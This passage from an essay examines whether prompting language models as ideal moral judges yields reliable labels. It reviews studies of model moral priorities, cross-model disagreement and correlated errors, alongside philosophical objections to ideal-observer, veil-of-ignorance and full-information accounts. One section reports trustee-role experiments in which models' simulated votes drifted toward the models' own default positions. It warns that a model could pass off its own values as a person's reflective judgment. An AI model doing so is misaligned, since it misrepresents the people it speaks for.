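The researchers then asked each version whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as a claim to have a duty to follow certain moral rules whatever the consequences. Of all the versions, the consequentialist one agreed most with utilitarian statements and least with deontological ones. The deontological version showed the reverse pattern. These patterns held even when all the safety examples came from a single category, such as harassment, though the consequentialist version's was weaker.

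The subordinate constitution had the least distinct effect, partly because the version trained on a broad range of safety examples hedged so much. The virtue-ethics result is hard to interpret because the model already agreed with most of the virtue-ethics statements before this training.

Because all the versions shared their pretraining, the differences between them must come from later training. However, Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, and endorsing a general principle differs from judging a case by it. Del Pinal and colleagues also did not test whether a prompt could override the moral leanings a model acquired in training. But their result suggests how an ideal-judge prompt that names no moral theory could produce consequentialist labels from one model and deontological labels from another.

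### What the defaults have in common

Models' stated priorities tend to be similar, even though their developers' constitutions may differ. When given no persona, the 15 models that Costa, Alves and Vicente tested averaged 4.41 for fairness and 4.11 for avoiding harm, against 2.55 for authority, 2.53 for loyalty and 1.95 for purity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, scoring 2.00 for avoiding harm and 2.50 for purity.

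In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rank the same five concerns. Five models ranked them in the order care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The other three each swapped one neighbouring pair, and all eight put purity last.

Models do not necessarily choose according to the priorities they state. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine providers chose between pairs of acts, and their choices gave each act an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Acts related to authority had the highest average rating in eight models, and acts related to loyalty had the highest in the other two. Care came second from last on average, although seven of the eight models in the ranking exercise had put it first.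 Purity was last in all ten. The differences are small. Under the usual chess formula, the 47-point gap between authority and purity would mean that authority wins about 57% of comparisons between the two.

The reasons models give for their verdicts also concentrate on a few values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared people's comments on 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" with verdicts and reasons from ten models in six families. They sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. The models' ten most common types made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. The two lists shared nine values, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and only 5.5% of people's.

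Some of that contrast comes from comparing thousands of commenters with ten models that answered repeatedly, since a person who had to explain forty verdicts would also repeat themselves. Within a single dilemma the gap was smaller, with a normalized entropy of 0.46 for the models' values and 0.57 for people's.

The models' verdicts were similarly one-sided. Where people were almost evenly divided over the narrator's conduct, the approval rate in the pooled verdicts of all ten models still differed from the human rate by about 30 percentage points. If people split 50–50, a gap that size puts about 80% of the models' verdicts on one side. Adding more models to a panel may therefore not add many more points of view. The gap doesn't prove that the models are wrong, since an ideal judge need not be as divided as the public.

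Russo and colleagues told models in the prompt which values people tend to raise on the topic of each dilemma. This improved the study's measure of alignment with people by 64.3%, but increased the diversity of the models' values by only 13.1%.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts with reasons on 500 short cases from ETHICS, a public collection of moral test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of human annotators on 88–89% of cases. On average, two of these models agreed on 91.2% of cases, compared with 88.1% for two people.

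The difference was larger for reasons than for verdicts. In one part of the test, people and models that judged an act wrong chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm or broken promises. The overlap between two sets of choices was measured as the number of principles in both divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.69 between pairs of these models, 0.42 between pairs of people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The last figure also includes four weaker models. So a model that reaches the same verdict as people may give different reasons for it, and other models will probably give the same reasons as that model. However, these questions may have been in all the models' training data, which would raise their agreement with each other.

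Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports that models differ from each other and from people in the moral concerns they rely on, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. Given this finding, the close agreement among the three frontier models is somewhat surprising. Part of the explanation may be that a questionnaire can detect differences in emphasis that don't change the verdict on a clear case.

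### Where models differ on the same case

The eight models agreed more on some classic dilemmas than on others. All eight approved of a husband stealing an unaffordable drug to save his wife's life, in a version where he had no lawful alternative. In the trolley problem, seven would pull the lever and Mistral's model declined to choose. In the footbridge dilemma, six would not push, Mistral's model again declined to choose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would push. A developer who used Gemini to label the footbridge case would therefore record the opposite verdict from one who used Claude or GPT-5.

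When a lifeboat could hold only eight of nine people, four models chose to leave the artist behind, three chose the grandmother, and one, Claude, chose an able-bodied sailor. Neuman and colleagues suggest that models agree less when a dilemma has no obvious way to minimize harm. When a model didn't give a clear answer at first, they pressed it for one, so some of these choices are less firm than they appear in a table of verdicts.

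In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5) on 100 cases. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same verdict on 79 cases. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance (α = 0.08) by Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but handles more than two judges.

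That value is less alarming than it looks because Madur put a case in this group only if the models had disagreed about it. Five judges form ten pairs, and with two possible verdicts, six pairs agree in a 4–1 split and four agree in a 3–2 split. The average was 5.4 agreeing pairs per case, so roughly 15 of the 21 cases had a single dissenter and about six split 3–2. The single dissents could reflect a different moral view or one of the response biases that vary from model to model.

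Two models picked at random would disagree on about 10% of the 100 cases, while switching on reasoning changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Across three runs of the same prompt, between zero and seven of the 100 cases received mixed verdicts, depending on the model and setting.

The choice of model therefore mattered most, but much less than on the Reddit dilemmas, where swapping models changed about 29% of verdicts. The Reddit verdicts had five categories instead of two, and Madur's set includes textbook cases with familiar answers.

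Reasoning barely changed how much the models agreed over all 100 cases, with alpha rising from 0.78 to 0.79. On the 21 disputed cases, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But Madur had selected these cases because the models disagreed on them when answering without reasoning, so some increase was likely on any second test.

Disagreement is much more common on requests designed to provoke it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set one legitimate value against another, such as a demand for a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. They gave the requests to twelve models from four developers. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most diverged on over 70,000. Claude models tended to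 prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models to prioritize emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models to prioritize efficiency. Because the replies were advice and writing rather than moral verdicts, these rates do not carry over to a simulated judge.

Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's published rules for its models and asked whether particular replies followed them. Any two of these models agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same rules differently. A prompt that describes an impartial, well-informed person in a few sentences leaves far more room for interpretation than those rules.

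### What agreement between families shows

A designer might respond by running the prompt on several model families and keeping only the labels they agree on. That would filter out the verdict in favor of pushing the person off the footbridge, which only Gemini gave. Agreement on the remaining labels is stronger evidence the more independent the models are.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all seven models it examined already distinguished the questionnaire's five moral concerns after pretraining alone. Post-training then changed this structure differently across model families. The result suggests that developers all start with moral concepts learned from large bodies of human writing, which probably overlap heavily, although distinguishing care from purity does not determine a model's verdict.

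Where an answer key exists, researchers can check whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. It found that errors were correlated, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which reply people prefer, and found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers disagree about how much using models from different developers reduces the correlation, but neither found the models to be independent.

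A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each pair of n judges has errors with correlation ρ, averaging their verdicts removes as much random error as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than two.

Nobody can calculate ρ for moral errors without an answer key, so unanimous verdicts have several possible explanations. The case may be clear, the models may have learned the same view from the same text, or their developers may have trained them towards similar ideas of a harmless answer. If five model families all find Dana's act permissible, the label probably does not depend on one developer's choices. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that an ideal judge would say the same, and it does not show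 whether the idealizing conditions had any effect, since the models might have agreed without them.

A split between model families is easier to interpret. When the prompt is identical and the verdicts differ by more than the noise floor, the difference comes from the models. A developer who used only one of them would not see the disagreement.

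## What a description of ideal conditions leaves undecided

When two models give opposite verdicts under the same ideal-judge prompt, one verdict may be wrong, or the description of the judge may be compatible with both. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how far a list of ideal qualities determines a judge's verdicts, and most of their objections also apply to prompts.

### What Firth's six qualities rule out

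Each of Firth's qualities rules out a kind of error, but none determines how much a promise weighs against a friend's distress, which is the main question in Dana's case.

| Quality | Error it excludes | What it leaves open for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-moral facts | Ignorance and false belief, such as not knowing how upset the friend was | How much each fact matters |
| Omnipercipient | Knowing a fact without picturing it, such as the brother stuck at home with his bags packed | Which pictured fact should count most |
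| Disinterested | Favouring a side because of a personal stake | Whether Dana owes a brother more than a friend |
| Dispassionate | Anger, pity or affection distorting the verdict | Why the observer would care about anyone |
| Consistent | Opposite verdicts on cases that are alike in every relevant respect | Which respects are relevant |
| Otherwise normal | Reactions that no human being would have | Whose upbringing counts as normal |

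The requirement to be dispassionate has drawn the most criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), Firth's observer has no particular interests and cannot feel emotion, which makes it sound indifferent as well as fair. The philosopher Richard Brandt came to doubt that anyone should trust the moral judgments of such a being. Yet Brandt had earlier praised the theory, in a list of its merits that Kawall quotes, for explaining why people's sympathies belong in moral reflection.

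Other philosophers have changed the list. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (Taliaferro, 2005) describes an observer with an "affective awareness" of everyone's point of view, and Campbell (2018) defends a spectator who is informed, rational and benevolent. A designer could reasonably copy any of these lists into a prompt. The benevolent judge might excuse Dana because her friend needed comfort, while the dispassionate one might give more weight to the promise.

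Adding qualities such as wisdom to the description can make it less useful as guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who isn't wise gains little from the advice to decide as a very wise observer would. The example prompt begins with "You are a wise judge", which sets a standard for the model but contains no instructions for meeting it.

Even requiring impartiality may assume a moral ideal that the theory was supposed to explain. Taliaferro answers that philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is desirable, so it can't be an obvious moral ideal. This reply weakens the charge of circularity, but it means that a designer who writes "impartial" in a prompt has taken a side in that disagreement.

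### Whether two ideal observers could disagree

In 1955 Brandt objected that two observers could have all the qualities Firth required and still react differently. Suppose one grew up where people treat promises to family as almost unbreakable, and the other where people drop everything for a friend in distress. Both know every fact about Dana, have no stake in her case, are consistent, and are normal by the standards of their own upbringing, yet one condemns her and the other doesn't.

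Firth's definition contains a reply to this. It makes an act right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If one observer approves and another disapproves, the theory implies that the act is neither right nor wrong, rather than both. This avoids a contradiction but leaves Dana's case without an answer.

Philosophers still disagree about how often ideal observers would reach different verdicts. Taliaferro reports that Thomas Carson developed a version of ideal observer theory in 1984 that accepts such disagreement, while Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect it. If Carson is right, a prompt that offers only "permissible" and "not permissible" forces the model to pick one even in cases where the theory would give no verdict. Two models that answer such a case differently could both be following the description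 of the ideal observer.

### One veil of ignorance, two distributions

Impartiality leaves more open than it seems to, including whether a decision wrongs someone. Bernard Gert calls people impartial towards a group in some respect if their actions in that respect do not depend on which members benefit or suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons, but tosses a coin to decide which of them inherits it. The toss is impartial, but it wrongs the son who was promised the heirloom. A judge who tossed a coin between Dana's brother and her friend would be impartial in the same way.

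John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi used a more demanding test. They imagined people choosing how to arrange a society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls called this restriction the veil of ignorance. It prevents people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't determine what they should choose.

Suppose ten people must choose between two arrangements, where higher numbers mean a better life:

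| | Nine of the people | The tenth person | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 10 each | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Arrangement B | 6 each | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being each person. The expected value of A is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, against 6 for B, so the chooser picks A. Rawls's choosers have no basis for assigning probabilities. They follow the maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcomes, and pick B because its worst outcome is 6, while A's is 1. Both methods are impartial, but they recommend opposite arrangements.

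*Original position arguments* (De Coninck and Van De Putte, 2024) also mentions an intermediate rule that gives weight α to the best outcome and 1 − α to the worst. For arrangement A this gives 10α + (1 − α) = 1 + 9α, while B is always worth 6. The chooser therefore prefers A when α is above 5/9 (about 0.56) and B when it is below, but ignorance of one's own place does not determine α.

De Coninck and Van De Putte also prove a general result. Roughly, an argument from the veil can support a rule for society if and only if the rule ignores which individual gets what, and under which circumstances. That excludes a rule such as "give Anna the most". Rules based on the average or the minimum are still allowed in this example, because both depend only on the ten numbers and not on who has them.

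Harsanyi thought Rawls had chosen the wrong rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his best-known example, a New Yorker who followed maximin would have to turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. The example above gives a similar result if the tenth person receives 5.9 under A. Maximin would still favour B, although nine people would each lose 4 points and one would gain only 0.1.

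Rawls recommended maximin only under three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists: people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, they care relatively little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have outcomes they couldn't accept. A flight to Chicago doesn't meet these conditions, because people can estimate the risk of a crash. The version with 5.9 probably doesn't either, since anyone who can live with 6 can presumably live with 5.9.

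But this doesn't remove the disagreement about justice. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separates maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, from the principle that a fair society favours its worst-off members, and gives reasons for the principle that don't depend on the rule. So someone could reject maximin as a decision rule and still choose B as the fairer arrangement.

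The two thinkers also differ about what an impartial person should know. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is ignorant only of which person they are. Rawls's choosers know general facts, such as how economies work, but nothing particular about themselves or their society. Rawls withheld the particular facts because existing desires may be products of injustice. In a segregated society, for example, a chooser who gives equal weight to everyone's preferences also counts the racist ones.

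A prompt can therefore describe conflicting conditions. "You know every relevant fact" fits Harsanyi's version, but on Rawls's version it removes the veil unless the designer has already decided which facts are relevant. Some researchers have tested prompts that put a model behind a veil of ignorance, and readers need to know which veil and which rule the prompt described to interpret the results.

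### How a judge becomes fully informed

Three philosophers have argued that there is no single response that a fully informed person would have. Their argument challenges full-information accounts, such as Rawls's definition of a person's good as the plan of life they would choose with full knowledge of their circumstances, abilities and interests. Full information looks less controversial than impartiality, since it is hard to see how knowing more could make a verdict worse.

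Brandt proposed that people's rational desires are the ones that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman objected that someone can learn the same fact from a sentence, a diagram or a film, and each may affect their desires differently. He saw no reason to treat one of them as the correct way to take in the fact.

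The same problem arises for Firth's observer. Omnipercipience requires it to picture every fact, but there are many ways to picture the brother's missed flight. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, vivid descriptions of suffering shifted people's verdicts. This is some evidence that presentation matters, but it is not decisive, because the participants were not fully informed and they may have learned something new from the vivid descriptions.

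In 1994, David Sobel asked how anyone could learn what very different lives are like. If someone lives them one after another, each life affects how the next one feels. A quiet village might seem peaceful after a frantic city but dull if it came first. The experience of some lives also depends on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who remembers a dozen other ways of living can't experience an Amish life the way someone who has known no other life does.

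One way round this is to erase the person's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. But people who suddenly recalled hundreds of lives might change so much that their preferences no longer showed what was good for the original person. They might even see an ordinary life the way most people would see life after a severe brain injury, and think their former self would be better off dead.

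Connie Rosati made a related point in 1995. People need certain traits to appreciate some lives, and these can be incompatible with the traits they need to appreciate others. Fully informing someone would then mean changing their character, and there are many ways to change it. Even if one of the resulting people gave a clear answer, the original person could ask why that person's preferences should have any authority.

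These objections concern what is good for a person, but some also apply to moral verdicts. To judge Dana, an omnipercipient observer has to grasp what the evening was like for her brother and for her friend. It may be more lenient if it takes in the friend's panic last than if it takes in the brother's disappointment last. Similarly, Tennant and colleagues found that language models often followed whichever consideration came last.

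Critics of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a very advanced AI, have raised the same worry. The order in which people encountered the arguments, and even their mood at the time, could affect which arguments they came to trust. There may be no standard way to make a person wiser, and different ways of doing so could lead the same person to different values.

### The best replies

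The simplest reply is that a judge doesn't need so much information in most cases. Kawall sees no reason to take seriously the possibility that an omniscient observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a distant planet. In many cases, ordinary people can find out the facts that matter. They also don't need to be certain what the observer would think, because a reliable method can provide knowledge even if it sometimes fails. Dana's case involves three people and one evening, so a judge doesn't need to live hundreds of lives to assess it.

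According to a second reply, different routes to full information could produce different answers, but the choice of route does not matter for a case if most routes lead to the same verdict. Defenders of Yudkowsky's proposal argue that the machine should act only where people's improved wishes agree. A designer could likewise keep only the labels that stay the same when the presentation and order of the facts change. This reply works only if enough cases pass that test, and critics of the proposal doubt that enough would.

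The most important reply is that imitating an ideal self differs from taking its advice. Peter Railton's version of the full-information account relies on what a fully informed self would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith later illustrated the difference with a squash player who has just lost badly. An ideally calm version of the player would cross the court and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got that close, so the ideal self would advise him to walk away.

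Treating the fully informed self as an adviser answers part of Rosati's and Sobel's objections. An adviser who has outgrown simple pleasures can still see that another person enjoys them, and needn't recommend the life that would suit the adviser. But the order in which the adviser learned the facts could still affect the advice. Someone also has to specify that the adviser cares about the actual person, since a fully informed self that despised its former self would make a poor adviser.

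The distinction matters for the wording of a prompt. An ideal judge in Dana's place would know exactly what to say to calm her friend, and might finish the call in two minutes and still reach the airport. A model asked "What would an ideal judge have done?" could therefore conclude that Dana should have left. If the question were "What would an ideal judge have advised Dana to do?", the model would have to consider what she could manage, and might conclude that she was right to stay. The second wording is safer if the label is meant to apply to ordinary people.

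### Describing a condition and meeting it

These debates assume that someone meets the ideal conditions, but the designer of a simulation only describes them. For example, the prompt "You know every relevant fact" does not specify whether Dana's friend was in danger.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 cases that all read exactly like Dana's. In 30 of them the friend was in danger, but the text doesn't say so. Suppose also that a fully informed judge would answer "permissible" in those 30 cases and "not permissible" in the other 70. A model can't tell the two groups apart, so it does best by answering "not permissible" every time, which matches the informed judge in 70 cases. If it answered "permissible" in a random 30 cases instead, it would match in only 58 on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58).

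Calling the judge omniscient cannot raise the number of matches above 70, but adding the missing fact to the text can. Even a model that only predicts the omniscient judge's verdict needs that fact. A model that always answers "not permissible" is also wrong in 30 cases, so repeatable verdicts are not necessarily correct.

Other conditions differ in how far a designer can make them true. The example prompt tells the judge that it has had as long as it needs to reflect, but asks for the verdict before the explanation. The designer could provide some reflection by letting the model reason first. "You have no stake in the outcome" was already true in the ordinary sense, because the model was not involved in the case, but the statement does not remove a bias acquired in training. Calling the judge consistent does not guarantee that it is, but a designer can test for consistency by running matched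 cases.

A description of ideal conditions also doesn't settle what a model will do in response to it. One proposal for controlling a future AI system would give it a single instruction: to do what a particular person would have wanted after careful thought. Supporters expect a more capable model to understand this instruction better. Critics point out that a model trained only to continue text would produce whatever usually follows such words in human writing, which may not be what the person would have wanted.

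The critics argue that such a model will probably produce a good proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers if asked for one, because people have written many correct proofs. But if someone asks for the plans of a working fusion power plant, it will produce fiction or mistakes, because nobody has written such plans. A better model would imitate the fiction more accurately.

Asking for an omniscient judge's verdict resembles the second kind of request, since no such judge has ever written one. Texts contain many wise characters, including priests, grandmothers, judges in novels and advice columnists. These characters may have good judgment, but they also share habits. If wise characters in fiction tend to forgive or to find fault on both sides, a model could copy that habit in cases where it leads to the wrong verdict.

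However, a model trained on the writing of millions of authors may not use everything it has learned when it answers a plain question. If asked only whether Dana's act was permissible, it might base its verdict on just the promise and the phone call. Adding a description of someone who considers everyone affected might lead it to take into account whether Dana could have phoned a taxi for her brother. The description adds no facts about the case, but it could make the model use more of what it has already learned about promises, brothers and taxis.

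The critics' argument applies most directly to models trained only to continue text. Developers train chatbots further to give answers that people or other models rate highly. This could make a chatbot more likely to attempt the task instead of writing a story about a wise judge. It could also teach the chatbot what raters consider wise, which is different from what an ideal judge would conclude.

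Related experiments give some support to both sides. Lee and colleagues made verdicts more consistent by asking models for a moral principle first, but telling models to ignore irrelevant stories did not reliably work. Neither experiment included a description of an ideal judge.

### What the two views predict

If the description mainly gives the model a character to imitate, the description's style should affect the verdicts most. Solemn placebo wording should shift them about as much as "impartial" or "fully informed" does. The shift should also be toward verdicts typical of wise characters, even on cases where the plain prompt already led the model to consider everything relevant. Replacing the wise grandmother with a stern magistrate who has the same ideal qualities could then reverse the shift.

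If the description of ideal conditions elicits knowledge or care, its content should matter more than its tone. Verdicts should change mostly in cases where the model, given the plain prompt, overlooks something it can identify when asked. Different conditions should also affect different cases. "Impartial" should matter most where one party tells the story, and "consider everyone affected" where the text barely mentions someone who is harmed.

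The two views also imply different results when the designer states the overlooked consideration in the case. Suppose the plain prompt yields "permissible" and the ideal-judge prompt yields "not permissible". If the verdicts differ because only the ideal-judge prompt brings the taxi into the model's reasoning, then stating that Dana could easily have called one should make the plain prompt yield "not permissible" too. If they differ because the model is imitating a wise character's manner, they should still differ after the change.

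Both views predict that idealization will not change the verdict when the model already gives the ideal judge's verdict by default, or when the verdict depends on a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model's training data. An experiment using only such cases would find no effect of idealization, whichever view was correct.

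## What happens when the prompt asks for long-term interests, impartiality or deliberation

No experiment has yet tested whether an ideal-judge prompt makes a model use more of its knowledge or only gives it a character to imitate. But in several experiments, researchers have asked models to do things an ideal judge should do, such as look beyond the short term, disregard their own position or discuss a question before deciding. When an answer changes in one of these experiments, the condition may have worked as intended, the model may have returned to its default, or the new prompt may have changed the question.

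### Predicting a vote or estimating a benefit

Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interest. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models vote differently in the two roles, and links the trustee role to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

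GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented American voters. Four models then cast each voter's votes on 30 policy statements, with two opposing statements for each of 15 topics. Ten topics were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. The other five were topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water.

The delegate prompts asked for a prediction, for example "How would this person vote on the given issue?" The trustee prompts asked the model to score, from 0 to 100, how well off the person would be if the proposal passed and if it failed. A formula then turned the scores into a vote for whichever outcome had the higher total.

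In one version, the model scored each of the next six five-year periods, and the total was

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. If α is 1, all six periods count equally. If α is 0.5, the first period has about half of the total weight.

In the other version, the model gave only a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome:

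U(α) = α × u_short + (1 − α) × u_long

A value of α near 1 therefore favours the long term in the first formula and the short term in the second. Fulay and colleagues average the results of both versions and in one comparison describe the long-term trustee as the case where α = 1. That description fits only the first formula, so they must have reversed the scale of the second if their description of the average is correct.

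Two of the votes show what the procedure can change. Maria is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave her a short-term score of 55 and a long-term score of 70 if the proposal passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. The second formula gives

passes: 55α + 70(1 − α) = 70 − 15α

fails: 75α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 25α

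The totals are equal at α = 0.5. The trustee votes "no", as the delegate did, if the short term has more than half the weight, and "yes" if it has less.

Margaret is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it gave her scores of 85 and 90 if the proposal passed, and 50 and 40 if it failed. The total is at least 85 for passing and at most 50 for failing, so the trustee votes "yes" at every value of α. Margaret's vote changed because the model estimated what she would gain instead of predicting what she would choose, not because of time weighting.

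### The pull towards the default

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, with no voter in the prompt, whether it would itself support the policy based on the benefit to society as a whole. The table shows how often the simulated votes on contested topics matched this default position.

| Model | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
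| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and all four models favoured an increase by default. But these comparisons change both the task and the time weighting, as do the separate comparisons of Margaret's and Maria's votes. Comparing a short-term trustee with a long-term one would isolate the time weighting. Fulay and colleagues plot agreement across the whole range of α and report that favouring the long term moves votes towards the default, but they give figures only for the combined change.

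GPT-4o-mini's votes moved towards "yes" both on statements it supported by default and on those it opposed. A return to its default would have moved its votes towards "no" on the statements it opposed, so something else also influenced them. On contested statements that it supported by default, average agreement with the default rose from about 62% to 96%. On those it opposed, agreement fell from about 60% to 43%. As a long-term trustee, it even supported opposite statements, voting to allow genetically modified food in practically every case and to ban it in 97% of cases.

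Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini isn't capable enough to give reliable scores. The pattern also resembles one that Huang found in Luna, a much newer model, which tended to affirm any proposal. A model's account of what would happen if a policy passed may draw mainly on the benefits its supporters claim. Asking about someone's interests would then favour whichever side the designer wrote down as the proposal.

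This can't explain the whole shift in the larger models. GPT-4o's agreement with its default also rose on most of the statements it opposed, though by less than on those it supported. On immigration, the four models' average opposition to a reduction rose from about 70% to 88%, so the change appeared under both wordings.

Votes on the topics with an expert consensus also moved, mostly towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Considering long-term interests may have improved the models' judgment, but a model that only returned to its default would have improved just as much, because the defaults already matched the experts in 39 of 40 combinations of model and statement. In the one exception, Claude opposed both allowing and banning genetically modified food, which looks more like a response to wording than a considered position. The test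 would need policies on which the model's default is wrong to separate better judgment from a return to the default.

The trustee's votes also differed less by party than the delegate's. On contested topics, the delegate matched the default on 19% of votes for Republican profiles and 92% for Democratic ones, while the long-term trustee matched it on 62% and 86%. Agreement fell for Democratic profiles, so the trustee was not simply voting for the default. The biographies still affected its votes, but political values had less influence.

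Some of that may come from how the prompts defined a benefit. Several listed money, relationships or career, and none asked the model to count living under policies one believes in. Margaret might consider herself worse off with a pension that she thinks the government has no business providing. She might also be wrong about her interests, which is why anyone would want a trustee. The experiment can't settle this, because Margaret is invented and no real voter reviewed the scores.

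It is also unclear whether agreement with the default is always the bias that Fulay and colleagues describe. The default prompt asked what would benefit society, while the trustee prompts asked what would benefit one member of it. An assumption that immigration makes countries richer would support the same answer to both questions, so a model's agreement could come from that one assumption. The assumption could still be false, and a developer would be mistaken to read the second answer as an independent judgment of Margaret's interests.

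The delegate's votes began far from the model's default because the model was predicting the choices of people who disagreed with it. An ideal-judge prompt about Dana normally includes no such person, so the model would already give its default verdict without the idealizing conditions, and a pull towards that default would produce no visible change. The pull would matter more if a designer asked what Dana's brother would think after long reflection, since the model could replace the brother's values with its own and present the result as his improved judgment.

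### Impartiality behind a veil

Experiments with people suggest roughly what an impartiality condition might do. Some ask participants to make a decision that affects several roles, either before or after they learn which role they will have. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reviews several studies that find this timing makes a difference and others that find mixed effects or none. Where there is an effect, people who don't yet know their role tend to be more generous to others.

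The same paper reports a similar result from its own experiment and explains that explicitly mentioning the uncertainty about roles awakens a moral concern that makes people more generous. If so, part of the effect in people comes from a reminder and not from ignorance of their role. A model has no stake in Dana's quarrel for a veil of ignorance to remove. Any effect of telling it "You do not know which of these people you will be" would have to come from the reminder or from a method of choosing that the sentence suggests.

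Neuman proposes an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations, but the draft reports no results. The experiment would compare a model's default choices with those it makes when it knows its position and when it is behind a veil of ignorance. It would also vary the probabilities behind the veil, with one condition specifying an equal chance of becoming each person and another weighting the chances by population. As worded, these two conditions are the same, because an equal chance of becoming each person already makes the model more likely to belong to a larger group. They differ only if the first means an equal chance of belonging to each group.

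Giving the chooser an equal chance of belonging to each group affected by a policy, rather than an equal chance of being each person, can reverse the choice. Suppose a policy gives 90 people 2 points each and takes 6 points each from 10 others. With equal chances of belonging to either group, the expected change is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so the chooser rejects the policy. With equal chances of being each person, it is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = +1.2, so the chooser accepts it. A model that calculates from the stated odds should therefore change its answer between the two prompts, while one that responds only to the theme of fairness would probably give the same answer to both.

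Neuman also suggests using fictional groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes, health and opportunities. If the model's choices change when familiar labels such as "rich" or "Muslim" replace the invented names but the circumstances stay the same, the model is responding to its associations with those labels. A further test makes a historically dominant group the poorest. A model that prioritises the worst off should favour that group, while one that follows familiar associations would favour the group that has usually been poor.

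Even if a model passed these tests, its impartiality might not come from the prompt. Neuman points out that an impartial-sounding answer could come from applying a principle consistently, from averaging the views in the training text, from the outlook of the educated institutions that wrote much of that text, or from later training that rewarded talk of fairness. Testing the same model before and after the later training would help identify the source of the impartiality. Comparing the veiled condition with the default would show whether the veil added anything.

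### Opinions that change without discussion

The effects of prompts that ask for deliberation are easier to compare with human data, because organizers of deliberative polls survey citizens before and after giving them balanced information and letting them discuss it. Two recent studies put simulated citizens through similar steps.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, first tested six models on policy questions from Korean surveys, each with two opposing positions. Six simulated citizens, usually three on each side, discussed a question for three rounds and answered it privately before the discussion and after each round. Between 35% and 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides over the three rounds.

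The transcripts looked like real deliberation. Two other models rated the discussions generated by GPT-6-sol, the study's main model. By their ratings, the share of turns responding to an earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. The number of different reasons the simulated citizens gave also nearly doubled.

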